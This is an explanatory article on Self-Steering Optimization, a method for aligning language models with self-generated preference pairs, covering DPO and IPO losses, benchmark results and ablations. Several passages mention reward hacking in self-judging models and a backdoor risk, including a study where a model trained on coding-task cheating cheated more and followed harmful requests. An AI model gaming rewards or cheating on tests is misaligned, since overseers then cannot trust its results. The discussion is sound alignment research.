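# Self-Steering Optimization (SSO): training a language model on preference pairs it generates itself

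## What problem is Self-Steering Optimization meant to solve?

Self-Steering Optimization (SSO) is a method for improving a large language model by training it on preference pairs that it generates itself. Each pair contains two responses to the same query, with the better one labeled as chosen and the worse one as rejected. Developers usually pay people for these labels or get them from a stronger model. SSO instead prompts one model twice, once with a good instruction and once with a bad one, and adds terms to the training loss that are meant to keep the pairs useful from one round of training to the next.

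Researchers at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at Alibaba developed SSO in two versions. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) posted the first as a preprint, *Aligning Large Language Models via Self-Steering Optimization*, in October 2024. They revised it heavily in June 2025 and published the revision as *Self-Steering Optimization* in the Findings volume of ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The first version trains a single model over three rounds, while the published version trains a copy of the model only to produce preference pairs. The two also differ in their losses and results, so numbers from one version don't apply to the other.

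### How a model learns from pairs

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers first train it to imitate good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next comes preference training, which uses comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

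The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that best trades reward $r$ against drift has a known formula: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard model of human preference, due to Bradley and Terry, uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

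$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The policy model $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss discourages drift from that copy. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data.

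Each fraction measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. Call $\beta$ times the logarithm of that fraction the implicit reward, $\hat r$. The gradient of the loss is then

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front scales the step. At the start, both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, once the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 10 and the rejected one's has fallen by 10, the factor is about 0.12. It keeps shrinking as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows in favor of the chosen response, but it never reaches zero.

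The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. When they trained a small model, Pythia-1.4B, with DPO on the AlpacaFarm preference data, both responses lost probability. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, a dataset that pairs responses from models of differing ability, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it. They attribute the contrast to how different the two responses in a pair are, if the model is large enough. SSO draws both responses from one model, so it seems closer to the case where both lose probability, unless something keeps the responses different.

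DPO has another weakness, and it explains the loss that SSO mostly uses. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that beats its rival every time. The Bradley-Terry model can represent certainty only as an infinite difference in reward, so DPO drives the rival's probability to zero whatever the penalty on drift. Most datasets hold one label per pair, and one label always looks like certainty. Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), drops the log-sigmoid and asks for a fixed margin:

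$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The constant $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. The loss is zero when the gap between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises if the gap widens further. Suppose a model starts out giving two responses equal probability and people always prefer one of them. DPO ends at 100% against 0% for every value of $\beta$. IPO stops at about 62% against 38% with $\tau = 1$, and at about 99% against 1% with $\tau = 0.1$.

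The margin is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that, as a result, a perfect IPO fit still leaves the rejected response more probable than the chosen one if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability more than $1/(2\tau)$ higher. IPO still suits a method that generates its own labels, because those labels are always recorded as certain. The first version of SSO builds on a standard preference loss, called its base loss, which is IPO in most experiments and DPO in a few.

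### What makes a pair worth training on

SSO aims for two properties in its preference pairs. The first is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response really is better than the rejected one. Accuracy matters because a gradient step on a mislabelled pair makes the worse response more likely and the better one less likely. DPO gives a pair more weight the more the model's own ranking contradicts the label, so on a mislabelled pair, a model that ranks the two responses correctly is pushed harder in the wrong direction than one that ranks them incorrectly.

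The other property is that the responses are on-policy, meaning the current policy model would be likely to produce them for the plain query, with no extra instruction attached. This matters mainly for the rejected response. Reducing the probability of a vile answer from one in a billion to one in a trillion frees almost no probability for better answers, and users would almost never see that answer anyway. Reducing the probability of an answer that the model gives one time in ten changes what users get. This argument has a limit, because a model's responses share parameters, so training against one response also changes the probability of similar ones. Even so, it gives a reason to prefer rejected responses that are ordinary mistakes over grotesque ones.

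Xiang and colleagues cite as evidence a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues, which compared a range of preference-training methods under controlled conditions. The simplest test was a toy problem with responses of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked at responses that the reference model rarely produced, and another at responses it produced often. Tajwar and colleagues then built similar cases with real language models and artificial rewards for response length, and finally trained on AlpacaFarm. They varied how on-policy the training was by changing how much data they sampled before updating the model. With larger batches, more of the data came from an outdated copy of the model.

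Fresher samples generally helped, but how much depended on which responses the reward favoured. When it favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference model seldom wrote, fresher sampling reached high reward faster. When it favoured responses close to the average length in the data, freshness made little difference. Freshness mattered most when the researchers also skewed the preference data away from what the reference model would write. An on-policy form of DPO, in which a reward model ranked new samples from the current model, beat ordinary DPO in the hard cases and matched it in the easy one, where the reward favoured near-average lengths.

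So the study supports using on-policy data to help a model reach good responses it seldom gives, but provides much less support for using it when the model already gives them. The study also tested a slightly different problem from SSO's, because its off-policy data were mostly stale, whereas SSO deals with responses that the current model has just generated under an altered prompt.

### Making pairs without human labels

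One way to avoid human labels is to have the model grade its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. For each new prompt, the model wrote four candidate responses and scored each one three times, from 0 to 5, against a written rubric. The researchers averaged the scores and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair for DPO. The improved model then repeated the process. The researchers had first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 sample evaluations, which they kept only if the resulting ranking matched a human one.

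The weak point is the model's grading. Before it had seen any sample evaluations, the model agreed with people about which of two responses was better 65.1% of the time. The sample evaluations raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of training on the model's own pairs raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human rankings, and the final model still disagreed with people on nearly one pair in five. The training pairs probably had somewhat fewer errors, because each consisted of the best and worst of four responses, which are easier to tell apart than two chosen at random. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the rubric. With a different scoring prompt, it was only 26.6% before the sample evaluations.

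In the first version of their paper, Xiang and colleagues describe this judging ability as "constrained and challenging to improve", and warn that it often leads to wrong labels and to reward hacking, in which training exploits flaws in the scoring. The figures from Yuan and colleagues support the claim that judging is hard to improve more than the warning about its effects, since agreement with people rose, but slowly. They did not test for reward hacking and list it as an open question. A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), gives some reason for concern, though its main purpose is to explain why the approach succeeds. It studies a simplified version in which a response's score is the log-probability the model gives it. Training on that score reinforces responses that are already likely under the model, including any errors it assigns high probability.

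The other way uses no judge. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, sampled one response under a prompt that encouraged some principle and another under a prompt that encouraged breaking it, then labelled the pair according to which prompt produced each response. They trained a preference model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. On harmlessness, helpfulness and story-outline tasks, this beat training on labels from an AI judge. Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues proposed a related method in 2024 for teaching a model to follow written principles without preference labels. Xiang and colleagues group the two methods as principle-based automated alignment (PBAA) and call the opposed instructions contrastive principles. PBAA is the baseline that SSO modifies. It takes less computation than the self-judging recipe, since it needs two responses per query and no grading,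 rather than four responses and twelve gradings.

A model asked "My flatmate never washes up. What should I do?" might suggest a calm conversation and a rota if it is also instructed to be harmless, or leaving the dirty pans in the flatmate's bed if it is instructed to be harmful. The instructions determine which answer to mark as chosen, so nobody has to read either one.

But the label records only which instruction the model received, not how well it complied. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) makes this objection to RLCD, noting that the response to the good prompt may not be the better one because models follow instructions imperfectly and sampling is random. To fix this, it also has the model score the pair, which reintroduces the judge.

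In the first version of their paper, Xiang and colleagues report that repeated training makes the problem worse. Each round makes it harder to generate good and bad responses that differ enough in quality, especially for small models, so accuracy falls and training can eventually collapse. In the example, this might happen if a model that has just been trained towards considerate answers suggests the rota even when the instruction asks for harm. The pair would then contain two decent answers, and the label for which is better would be close to random.

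If the model does follow the bad instruction, its response is far off-policy. It would almost never suggest the pans in the bed in reply to the plain query, so lowering that response's probability achieves little. The good instruction can cause a milder form of this problem if it draws out a style the model would not otherwise use. A harsher bad instruction makes the label more likely to be correct but the response less typical. SSO is meant to avoid this trade-off by training the model itself, with added loss terms, to produce pairs that differ clearly in quality but stay close to its normal output.

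### The data and the tests

SSO takes only the queries from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with responses from several models, and generates its own preference pairs. The main comparison is with a model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs, which the first version of the paper calls the "annotated data" baseline. GPT-4 labeled those pairs, so beating this baseline would show that SSO can outperform training on a stronger model's labels, but not how it compares with training on human labels.

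Two benchmarks measure the quality of open-ended answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer, normally one by GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Judges tend to favour long answers. In the self-judging experiments, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over three iterations while the average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. SSO's results therefore use the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions on subjects from mathematics to role-play, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. To save money on AlpacaEval, the first version of SSO uses GPT-4o as the judge and GPT-4 as the opponent, so its win rates are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

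## How did the first version work, and did it hold up over three rounds?

In the first version, one model writes the preference pairs and then trains on them. For each query, it picks the two most important features of a good reply from a list of seven: safety, logicality, comprehensiveness, helpfulness, literariness, accuracy and engagement. In the prompt's worked examples, a subtraction problem gets logicality and accuracy, and a request for English swear words gets safety and engagement. Xiang and colleagues wrote a good and a bad principle for each feature. For accuracy, the good principle asks for verified facts and sources, and the bad one asks for guesswork and outdated information with no references.

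The model then answers the query three times: with good principles attached, with bad ones, and with none. Call the three prompts $x^+$, $x^-$ and $x$, and the three responses $y^+$, $y^-$ and $y^o$, where $y^o$ is the ordinary response. PBAA, the baseline, uses only $y^+$ and $y^-$, and applies the base loss to them with the plain query as the prompt. SSO keeps that term and adds two more, $G$ and $W$:

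$$\mathcal{L} = W \cdot \big[\,0.1\,G + \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(x,\, y^+,\, y^-)\,\big]$$

The updated model then starts the next round on new queries.

### Keeping the two responses apart

$G$ is meant to stop the good and bad responses from converging over the rounds. It applies the base loss twice more, under the altered prompts:

$$G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(x^+,\, y^+,\, y^-) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(x^-,\, y^o,\, y^+)$$

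The first term trains the model to prefer the good response when it is given the good principle. The second trains it to prefer its ordinary response to the good one when it is given the bad principle.

In the example of the flatmate who never washes up, the base loss teaches the model to suggest a rota, but the model may then suggest one under the bad principle too. The second term might help because it makes the rota less likely relative to the ordinary response whenever the bad principle is present.

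A more obvious second term would be $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(x^-, y^-, y^+)$, which rewards the model for suggesting the pans go in the flatmate's bed when told to be harmful. Xiang and colleagues rejected it because it would train the model to obey bad instructions. They call this weakness a backdoor, which anyone could trigger by attaching such an instruction.

Later evidence on this worry is mixed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studies a technique that deliberately trains models on bad outputs under instructions that request them, so that the models don't produce such outputs when nobody asks. Qwen 2.5 7B, trained this way on examples of cheating at coding tasks, cheated more when asked to and complied more with unrelated harmful requests. But a model trained on Reddit arguments produced less harassment when told to be mean. So the rejected term could create the backdoor, but wouldn't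 necessarily do so.

The term that SSO uses instead also affects later rounds. The model writes $y^o$ before the round's update, so if training works as intended, the next round's rejected responses should resemble the model's earlier output and trail its current ability by about a round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried a more direct form of this idea on models that grade their own responses. When Llama 3.1-8B was trained with ordinary self-grading, the gap between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave to chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over the rounds. The paper's method takes rejected responses from the initial model when these score lower than the current model's worst, and improves the chosen responses with a further-trained copy. It reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for ordinary self-grading. The shrinking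 gap supports SSO's motive, but the experiment changed both the chosen and the rejected responses and relied on a judge.

### Weighting the pair by its probability

$W$ concerns the other aim, keeping responses on-policy. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$W = \sigma\big(-(0.66\,a + 0.34\,b)\big)$$

Log-probabilities are never positive, so $W$ lies between 0.5 and 1. A pair with $a = -0.5$ and $b = -1.0$ gets a weight of about 0.66, while a more probable pair, with $a = -0.2$ and $b = -0.3$, gets about 0.56. So less probable pairs get larger weights, which looks backwards for a method meant to use on-policy data.

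The explanation is that gradients flow through $W$. What follows is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental finding. Write $\ell$ for the expression in square brackets, which is never negative under IPO or DPO. By the product rule, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$-W\,\nabla \ell \;+\; \ell\, W(1-W)\,\big(0.66\,\nabla a + 0.34\,\nabla b\big)$$

The first part is ordinary preference training, scaled by $W$. The second part raises $a$ and $b$, so it makes both responses more probable, including the rejected one. This effect shrinks as the model fits the pair and $\ell$ approaches zero.

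For the rejected response, then, $W$ pulls the log-probability up while the base loss pushes it down. Suppose the base loss is IPO with $\tau = 0.1$. At the start of training each IPO term equals 25, so $\ell$ is 30. With $W = 0.66$, the pull has a coefficient of about 2.3 and the push about 6.6. If the code computes IPO on per-token averages, the pull cancels about a third of the push. If it uses the log-probability of the whole response, the pull shrinks in proportion to response length, and for a response of 400 tokens it is less than a thousandth of the push. In both cases, $W$ weakens the push but does not reverse it.

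*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method with a similar aim, does nearly the opposite. It reweights existing preference pairs so that those the current model would be likely to write count for more. In its simplest form, the weight is $e^{a+b}$, which gives 0.22 for the first pair above and 0.61 for the second. WPO also detaches the weight, so no gradient flows through it. The weight therefore changes how much the model learns from a pair but adds no training signal of its own. The default form also corrects for how uncertain the model is at each token.

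Zhou and colleagues then tested which response the weight should depend on. Weighting by the rejected response alone generally matched the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. SSO puts about two thirds of its emphasis on the chosen response. Because the two methods' weights work so differently, this result doesn't show that SSO's split is wrong, but it doesn't support the split either.

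Neither weight exactly corrects for off-policy data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an exact correction needs the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. SSO could calculate this ratio because the same model wrote the response under a known prompt. For long responses, however, the ratio would vary greatly from pair to pair.

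### Win rates by round

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, starting from both an SFT model and the developer's instruct model. Each round used a third of UltraFeedback's queries, or about 20,000. The base loss was IPO and GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. An appendix adds two Llama 3-8B models. These are the length-controlled win rates, in percent:

| Starting model | Before training | PBAA, rounds 1, 2, 3 | SSO, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
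|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 SFT | 6.4 | 12.3, 14.9, 2.6 | 10.2, 12.5, 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 32.8 | 40.2, 37.8, 27.2 | 39.0, 40.7, 39.2 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 33.2 | 34.6, 32.0, 30.7 | 34.9, 35.1, 36.2 |
| Llama 3 SFT | 13.3 | 29.4, 30.8, 15.2 | 24.2, 29.8, 32.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 33.6 | 37.4, 35.5, 25.6 | 36.6, 37.6, 33.1 |

PBAA collapsed on the Llama 3.1 SFT model. By round three its responses averaged 9,160 characters, against 2,274 for SSO, and it won fewer comparisons than the model had before any training. On the Qwen2 SFT model the two methods finished close together, with SSO at 17.3% and PBAA at 16.9%.

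PBAA was ahead after round one on all four Llama models. SSO learns more slowly at first but keeps its gains for longer. This is useful to a developer who plans to run many rounds, but much less so to one who can test the model after each round and keep the best one. SSO's best round beat PBAA's by 0.1 points on the Llama 3.1 SFT model (15.0% against 14.9%), by 1.9 on the Llama 3 SFT model, and by 0.5, 1.6 and 0.2 on the three instruct models. Zhou and colleagues trained their models with five random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points on the same benchmark, although with a different judge. Most of the best-round differences are too small to distinguish from noise, but the round-three differences on the Llama models are large enough to distinguish.

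Whether training holds up over several rounds also depends on the base loss. When Xiang and colleagues replaced IPO with DPO on the instruct models, the baseline without $W$ and $G$ no longer collapsed. On Llama 3.1, it rose to 40.0% by round three, and SSO reached 41.4%. On Qwen2, it ended at 32.9%, slightly below its starting point, and SSO at 37.2%.

### Where SSO also wore out

SSO did not consistently improve scores over the three rounds. Llama 3 Instruct's score fell from 37.6% in round two to 33.1% in round three, just below where it began. The Llama 3.1 SFT model's AlpacaEval score rose in round three, but its scores fell on MT-Bench and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

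Responses also kept getting longer under SSO. On Qwen2 Instruct, the average grew from 1,786 characters to 2,062, 2,390 and 2,789, so each round added more than the one before. Growth also accelerated on the other two instruct models and the Llama 3 SFT model. Responses grew more slowly with SSO than with PBAA, which reached 4,458 characters on Qwen2 Instruct, but these figures show no sign that the growth would have levelled off in a fourth round.

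Growth of this kind is common when a model trains repeatedly on its own responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes how training reinforces long responses that win, so the next round's responses start out longer. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds without a length penalty produced responses about three times as long as GPT-4's and a length-controlled win rate of only 12%. SSO's principles probably add to the problem. The good principle for comprehensiveness is to include links, references and examples, while the bad one is to give "minimal information". When the model picks that feature, the label is likely to favour the longer response.

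The comparison with annotated data is also less one-sided than the Qwen2 results suggest. By round three, UltraFeedback's GPT-4-labeled pairs did about as well as SSO's pairs, or slightly better, on three Llama models. They took the Llama 3 SFT model to 33.8% in round two and 33.2% in round three, while SSO's best was 32.7%. On Llama 3 Instruct, UltraFeedback's best was 37.5% and SSO's was 37.6%, but only UltraFeedback stayed at that level in round three. UltraFeedback also caught up with SSO on Llama 3.1 Instruct, reaching 39.3% in round three.

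Training on UltraFeedback's pairs, however, made Qwen2 Instruct much worse. The win rate fell from 35.6% in round one to 31.0% and then 19.3%, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark dropped from 50.4% before training to 30.6%. Response length barely changed between rounds. GPT-4 had labeled these pairs before training began, so the labels could not have become less accurate as the model trained. Falling label accuracy therefore can't be the only reason repeated training goes wrong, and SSO's stability on this model may be partly due to something other than better pairs.

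Other studies point to causes of that sort. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 28.7% in round two and dropped to 23.4% in round three, but using a reference model merged from earlier versions kept the score rising throughout, to 38.8%. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can break while its preference loss still looks healthy. Training can shift the model's internal states in the same direction for both chosen and rejected responses. The loss depends on the difference between the two, so it barely changes, and the shift can grow until one token dominates the output. Under a loss based on average log-probability per token, 14 of 17 base models collapsed like this or into repeating forms of a single word. Li and colleagues did not test IPO, and ordinary DPO did not collapse in their runs, so this is only one possible account of what happened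 to PBAA.

### Removing one term at a time

Xiang and colleagues repeated the training on both main instruct models without $W$, without $G$ and without either, which turns SSO back into PBAA. After round three, the win rates and average lengths in characters were:

| Loss | Qwen2 Instruct | Length | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSO | 36.2% | 2,789 | 39.6% | 2,670 |
| Without $W$ | 36.1% | 4,512 | 30.4% | 2,805 |
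| Without $G$ | 36.0% | 2,799 | 34.3% | 2,675 |
| Without both | 30.7% | 4,458 | 27.2% | 2,936 |

(The main results give 39.2% for SSO on Llama 3.1, a small discrepancy that the paper does not explain.)

Both terms seem to matter on Llama 3.1, where removing $W$ lowers the score by about 9 points and removing $G$ by about 5. On Qwen2, removing either one lowers the score by only about 0.1 points, but removing both lowers it by 5.5, so either term is apparently enough for that model. The terms differ more clearly in their effect on length. Qwen2's responses grow as long as PBAA's without $W$ but stay as short as SSO's without $G$. So $W$ restrains length, at least on Qwen2, although length enters its formula only through the per-token averages.

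On Llama 3.1, the version without $W$ already scored lower than full SSO after round two (37.4% versus 40.7%). The version without $G$ still scored 40.1%, so the evidence that Llama 3.1 needs $G$ comes mostly from one round of one training run.

### A filtered dataset from the leftovers

Xiang and colleagues turned the pairs generated in the experiments into a fixed dataset for ordinary one-off training. They took pairs from every model and method in rounds one and two, but only SSO's pairs from round three, because the other methods' labels were often less accurate by then. Removing duplicates left nearly 300,000 pairs, and dropping those whose responses differed in length by more than 3,000 characters left about 226,000. They then had Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-Instruct judge each pair and removed it if either model preferred the rejected response, which left about 110,000. Finally,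 they balanced the lengths and kept one pair per query, leaving just over 50,000.

At least one of the two judge models disagreed with the label on roughly half of the pairs. The true error rate is surely lower, because small judge models make many mistakes, and discarding a pair whenever either one disagrees removes many good pairs. Still, the figure is worrying for a method that relies on the prompt to supply the label.

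Training on the filtered pairs raised the Llama 3.1 SFT model's score from 6.4% to 18.0%, compared with 11.5% for UltraFeedback and 15.0% for three rounds of SSO. Its responses were also much shorter than those after three rounds of SSO, averaging 1,319 characters. On Llama 3.1 Instruct, the filtered pairs and UltraFeedback scored about the same on AlpacaEval (41.5% and 41.2%), but the filtered pairs did better on MT-Bench (8.58 to 8.13). The filtered pairs also raised a reward model's score from 90.8 to 91.7 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. These gains can't be credited to $W$ and $G$, because the dataset includes PBAA's pairs and was filtered with the kind of model judging that SSO was designed to avoid.

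## How does the published version work, and what did it achieve?

The published version gives the job of writing preference pairs to a separate model, the data generator. The method has four steps:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a good and a bad principle for each query.
2. The policy model answers the query with the good principle attached, with the bad one, and with neither.
3. A copy of the policy model trains on these responses, using 8,000 queries, and becomes the data generator.
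4. The data generator writes preference pairs, and the original policy model trains on them with plain DPO.

As before, $x^+$, $x^-$ and $x$ are the three prompts, and $y^+$, $y^-$ and $y^o$ are the policy model's responses to them.

### Principles written for each query

The first version used a fixed set of principles for seven features, such as accuracy and safety, but the published version uses principles that fit the query. For a request to put some similes in order, the good principle is to give the final ordered list and any context that would help the user understand it. The bad principle is to ignore the request, offer unrelated information and leave the user "confused and without a clear solution".

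These principles carry information from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which reads each query and writes down what a good answer should contain. It isn't shown the responses and doesn't label them. In their introduction, Xiang and colleagues describe SSO as working without external models, which is true only if Qwen2.5-72B doesn't count as one.

The prompt for writing principles contains three worked examples, and two of them show how a principle can go wrong. In one, the user poses a subtraction problem and asks for only the final number. The good principle is to connect each step of reasoning clearly, so a model that follows it may break the user's instruction. In the other, the user asks for some English swear words. The bad principle is to list them, which many people would prefer, and the good one is to decline politely and explain why such language is inappropriate.

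### Training the data generator

The generator's loss has one part for each kind of principle:

$$\mathcal{L}^+ = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(x^+,\, y^+,\, y^-) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x^+,\, y^+)$$

$$\mathcal{L}^- = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(x^-,\, y^o,\, y^+) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x^-,\, y^o)$$

The base loss takes a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, in that order. The SFT loss is the ordinary imitation loss, which falls as the given response becomes more probable.

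$\mathcal{L}^+$ trains the generator to write the good response rather than the bad one when it has the good principle. $\mathcal{L}^-$ trains it to write the ordinary response rather than the good one when it has the bad principle. Neither part rewards $y^-$, the response the policy model gave under the bad principle.

With DPO as the base loss and $\beta = 0.1$, the preference term in $\mathcal{L}^-$ starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the generator is initially identical to the reference model and the margin between the two implicit rewards is zero. If training raises the log-probability of $y^o$ by 4 and lowers that of $y^+$ by 6, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1.0$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(1.0) = 0.313$.

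As with any DPO loss, the preference term would fall just as far if $y^o$ lost 2 in log-probability and $y^+$ lost 12. The imitation term discourages this because it rises when $y^o$ loses probability.

The formulas imply that the imitation terms have different effects in the two parts of the loss. The policy model wrote $y^+$ in reply to $x^+$, and the generator begins as a copy of that model. Imitating these samples therefore doesn't change the generator on average at first, provided the sampling used the model's unaltered probabilities. The term instead resists changes the preference term might cause. But the policy model wrote $y^o$ in reply to the plain query, and $\mathcal{L}^-$ trains the generator to write it in reply to $x^-$, so imitation changes the generator from the first step. If this term acted alone, with unlimited data, the generator would end up answering under the bad principle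 exactly as the policy model answers with no principle.

In the example of the flatmate who never washes up, suppose the policy model would ordinarily suggest leaving a note in the kitchen. A trained generator should still suggest the rota under the good principle, but under the bad one it should suggest something close to the note rather than the pans in the bed. The policy model then learns to prefer the rota to a suggestion it might have made itself.

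The drawback is that the two responses differ less in quality. A rota is clearly better than pans in the bed, but only somewhat better than a note. For some queries the ordinary response will be as good as the prompted one, which makes the label close to random. Researchers who build test sets with similar prompting often add a check. For the factuality test in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) got wrong answers by instructing models to make subtle factual errors, but they used a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. SSO has no such check and depends on the generator's training to keep the labels right.

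### What changed from the first version

The preference terms in $\mathcal{L}^+$ and $\mathcal{L}^-$ are the same two that made up $G$ in the first version. There they had a weight of 0.1 and were added to a base loss that trained the model on the plain query. Now they are the main part of the generator's loss, and the policy model trains on the plain query separately. The published version drops the weight $W$, which was meant to keep responses on-policy. The imitation term on $y^o$ now does this more directly, at least for the rejected response. The chosen response still comes from a model with a good principle in its prompt, so it may be in a style that the policy model would rarely use without that principle.

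Separating the generator from the policy model also removes most of the worry about a backdoor. Only the generator trains on prompts with bad principles, and developers can discard it after it writes the preference pairs, so users interact only with the policy model.

This arrangement takes more computation because it needs a 72-billion-parameter model to write the principles, three responses per query to train the generator, a second training run, and two more responses for each pair in the final dataset. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge the computation required as a limitation.

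The published version also reports no round-by-round results, although its abstract still motivates the method with the "unpredictable benefits during iterative optimization" that Xiang and colleagues attribute to poor data in earlier work. The first version's main evidence was that SSO kept its gains over three rounds on models where PBAA lost them. The published results show how good the pairs are, but not whether the new generator would still work if the process were repeated.

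### Win rates against the baselines

These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after DPO training, in percent:

| Starting model | Before training | UltraFeedback | PBAA | SSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 SFT | 20.6 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2 SFT | 20.1 | 20.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 19.5 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 36.5 |

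SSO has the highest score on all four models. Its lead over PBAA is 5.5 points on the Llama 3 SFT model and 5.3 on the Qwen2 SFT model, but 1.8 on each instruct model. Zhou and colleagues found variation of up to 1.7 points between random seeds, so the leads on the SFT models are probably real, but those on the instruct models might be due to chance.

PBAA achieved most of SSO's improvement over the starting models without a trained generator. On Qwen2 Instruct, PBAA gained 15.2 points and SSO gained 17.0, so PBAA achieved about 90% of SSO's gain. The share was about 75% on the Qwen2 SFT model and between 60% and 70% on the two Llama models.

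PBAA did far worse in the first version. With DPO as the base loss, three rounds of PBAA left Qwen2 Instruct slightly below its starting score. The two versions used different judging setups, and Qwen2 Instruct scored 33.2% before training in one and 19.5% in the other, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the change from a slight loss to a 15-point gain is hard to attribute to the judge alone. Something in the new setup made contrastive prompting itself much more effective, and the query-specific principles are an obvious candidate.

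UltraFeedback's pairs, by contrast, barely helped, adding 1.4 points or less to three of the models. In the paper's first version, they had roughly matched SSO on three Llama models by the last round, so they seem to be an unusually weak baseline here.

The SFT models must also have changed. Qwen2 SFT started at 12.1% in the first version, far behind Qwen2 Instruct, but the two start level in the published version. After SSO, the SFT models lead the instruct models by 6.5 points for Qwen2 and 9.4 for Llama 3. Perhaps the developers' preference training had already made the easiest changes to the instruct models, although Qwen2 Instruct still had plenty of room to improve.

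Response length makes the smaller differences harder to interpret. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as its opponent's.

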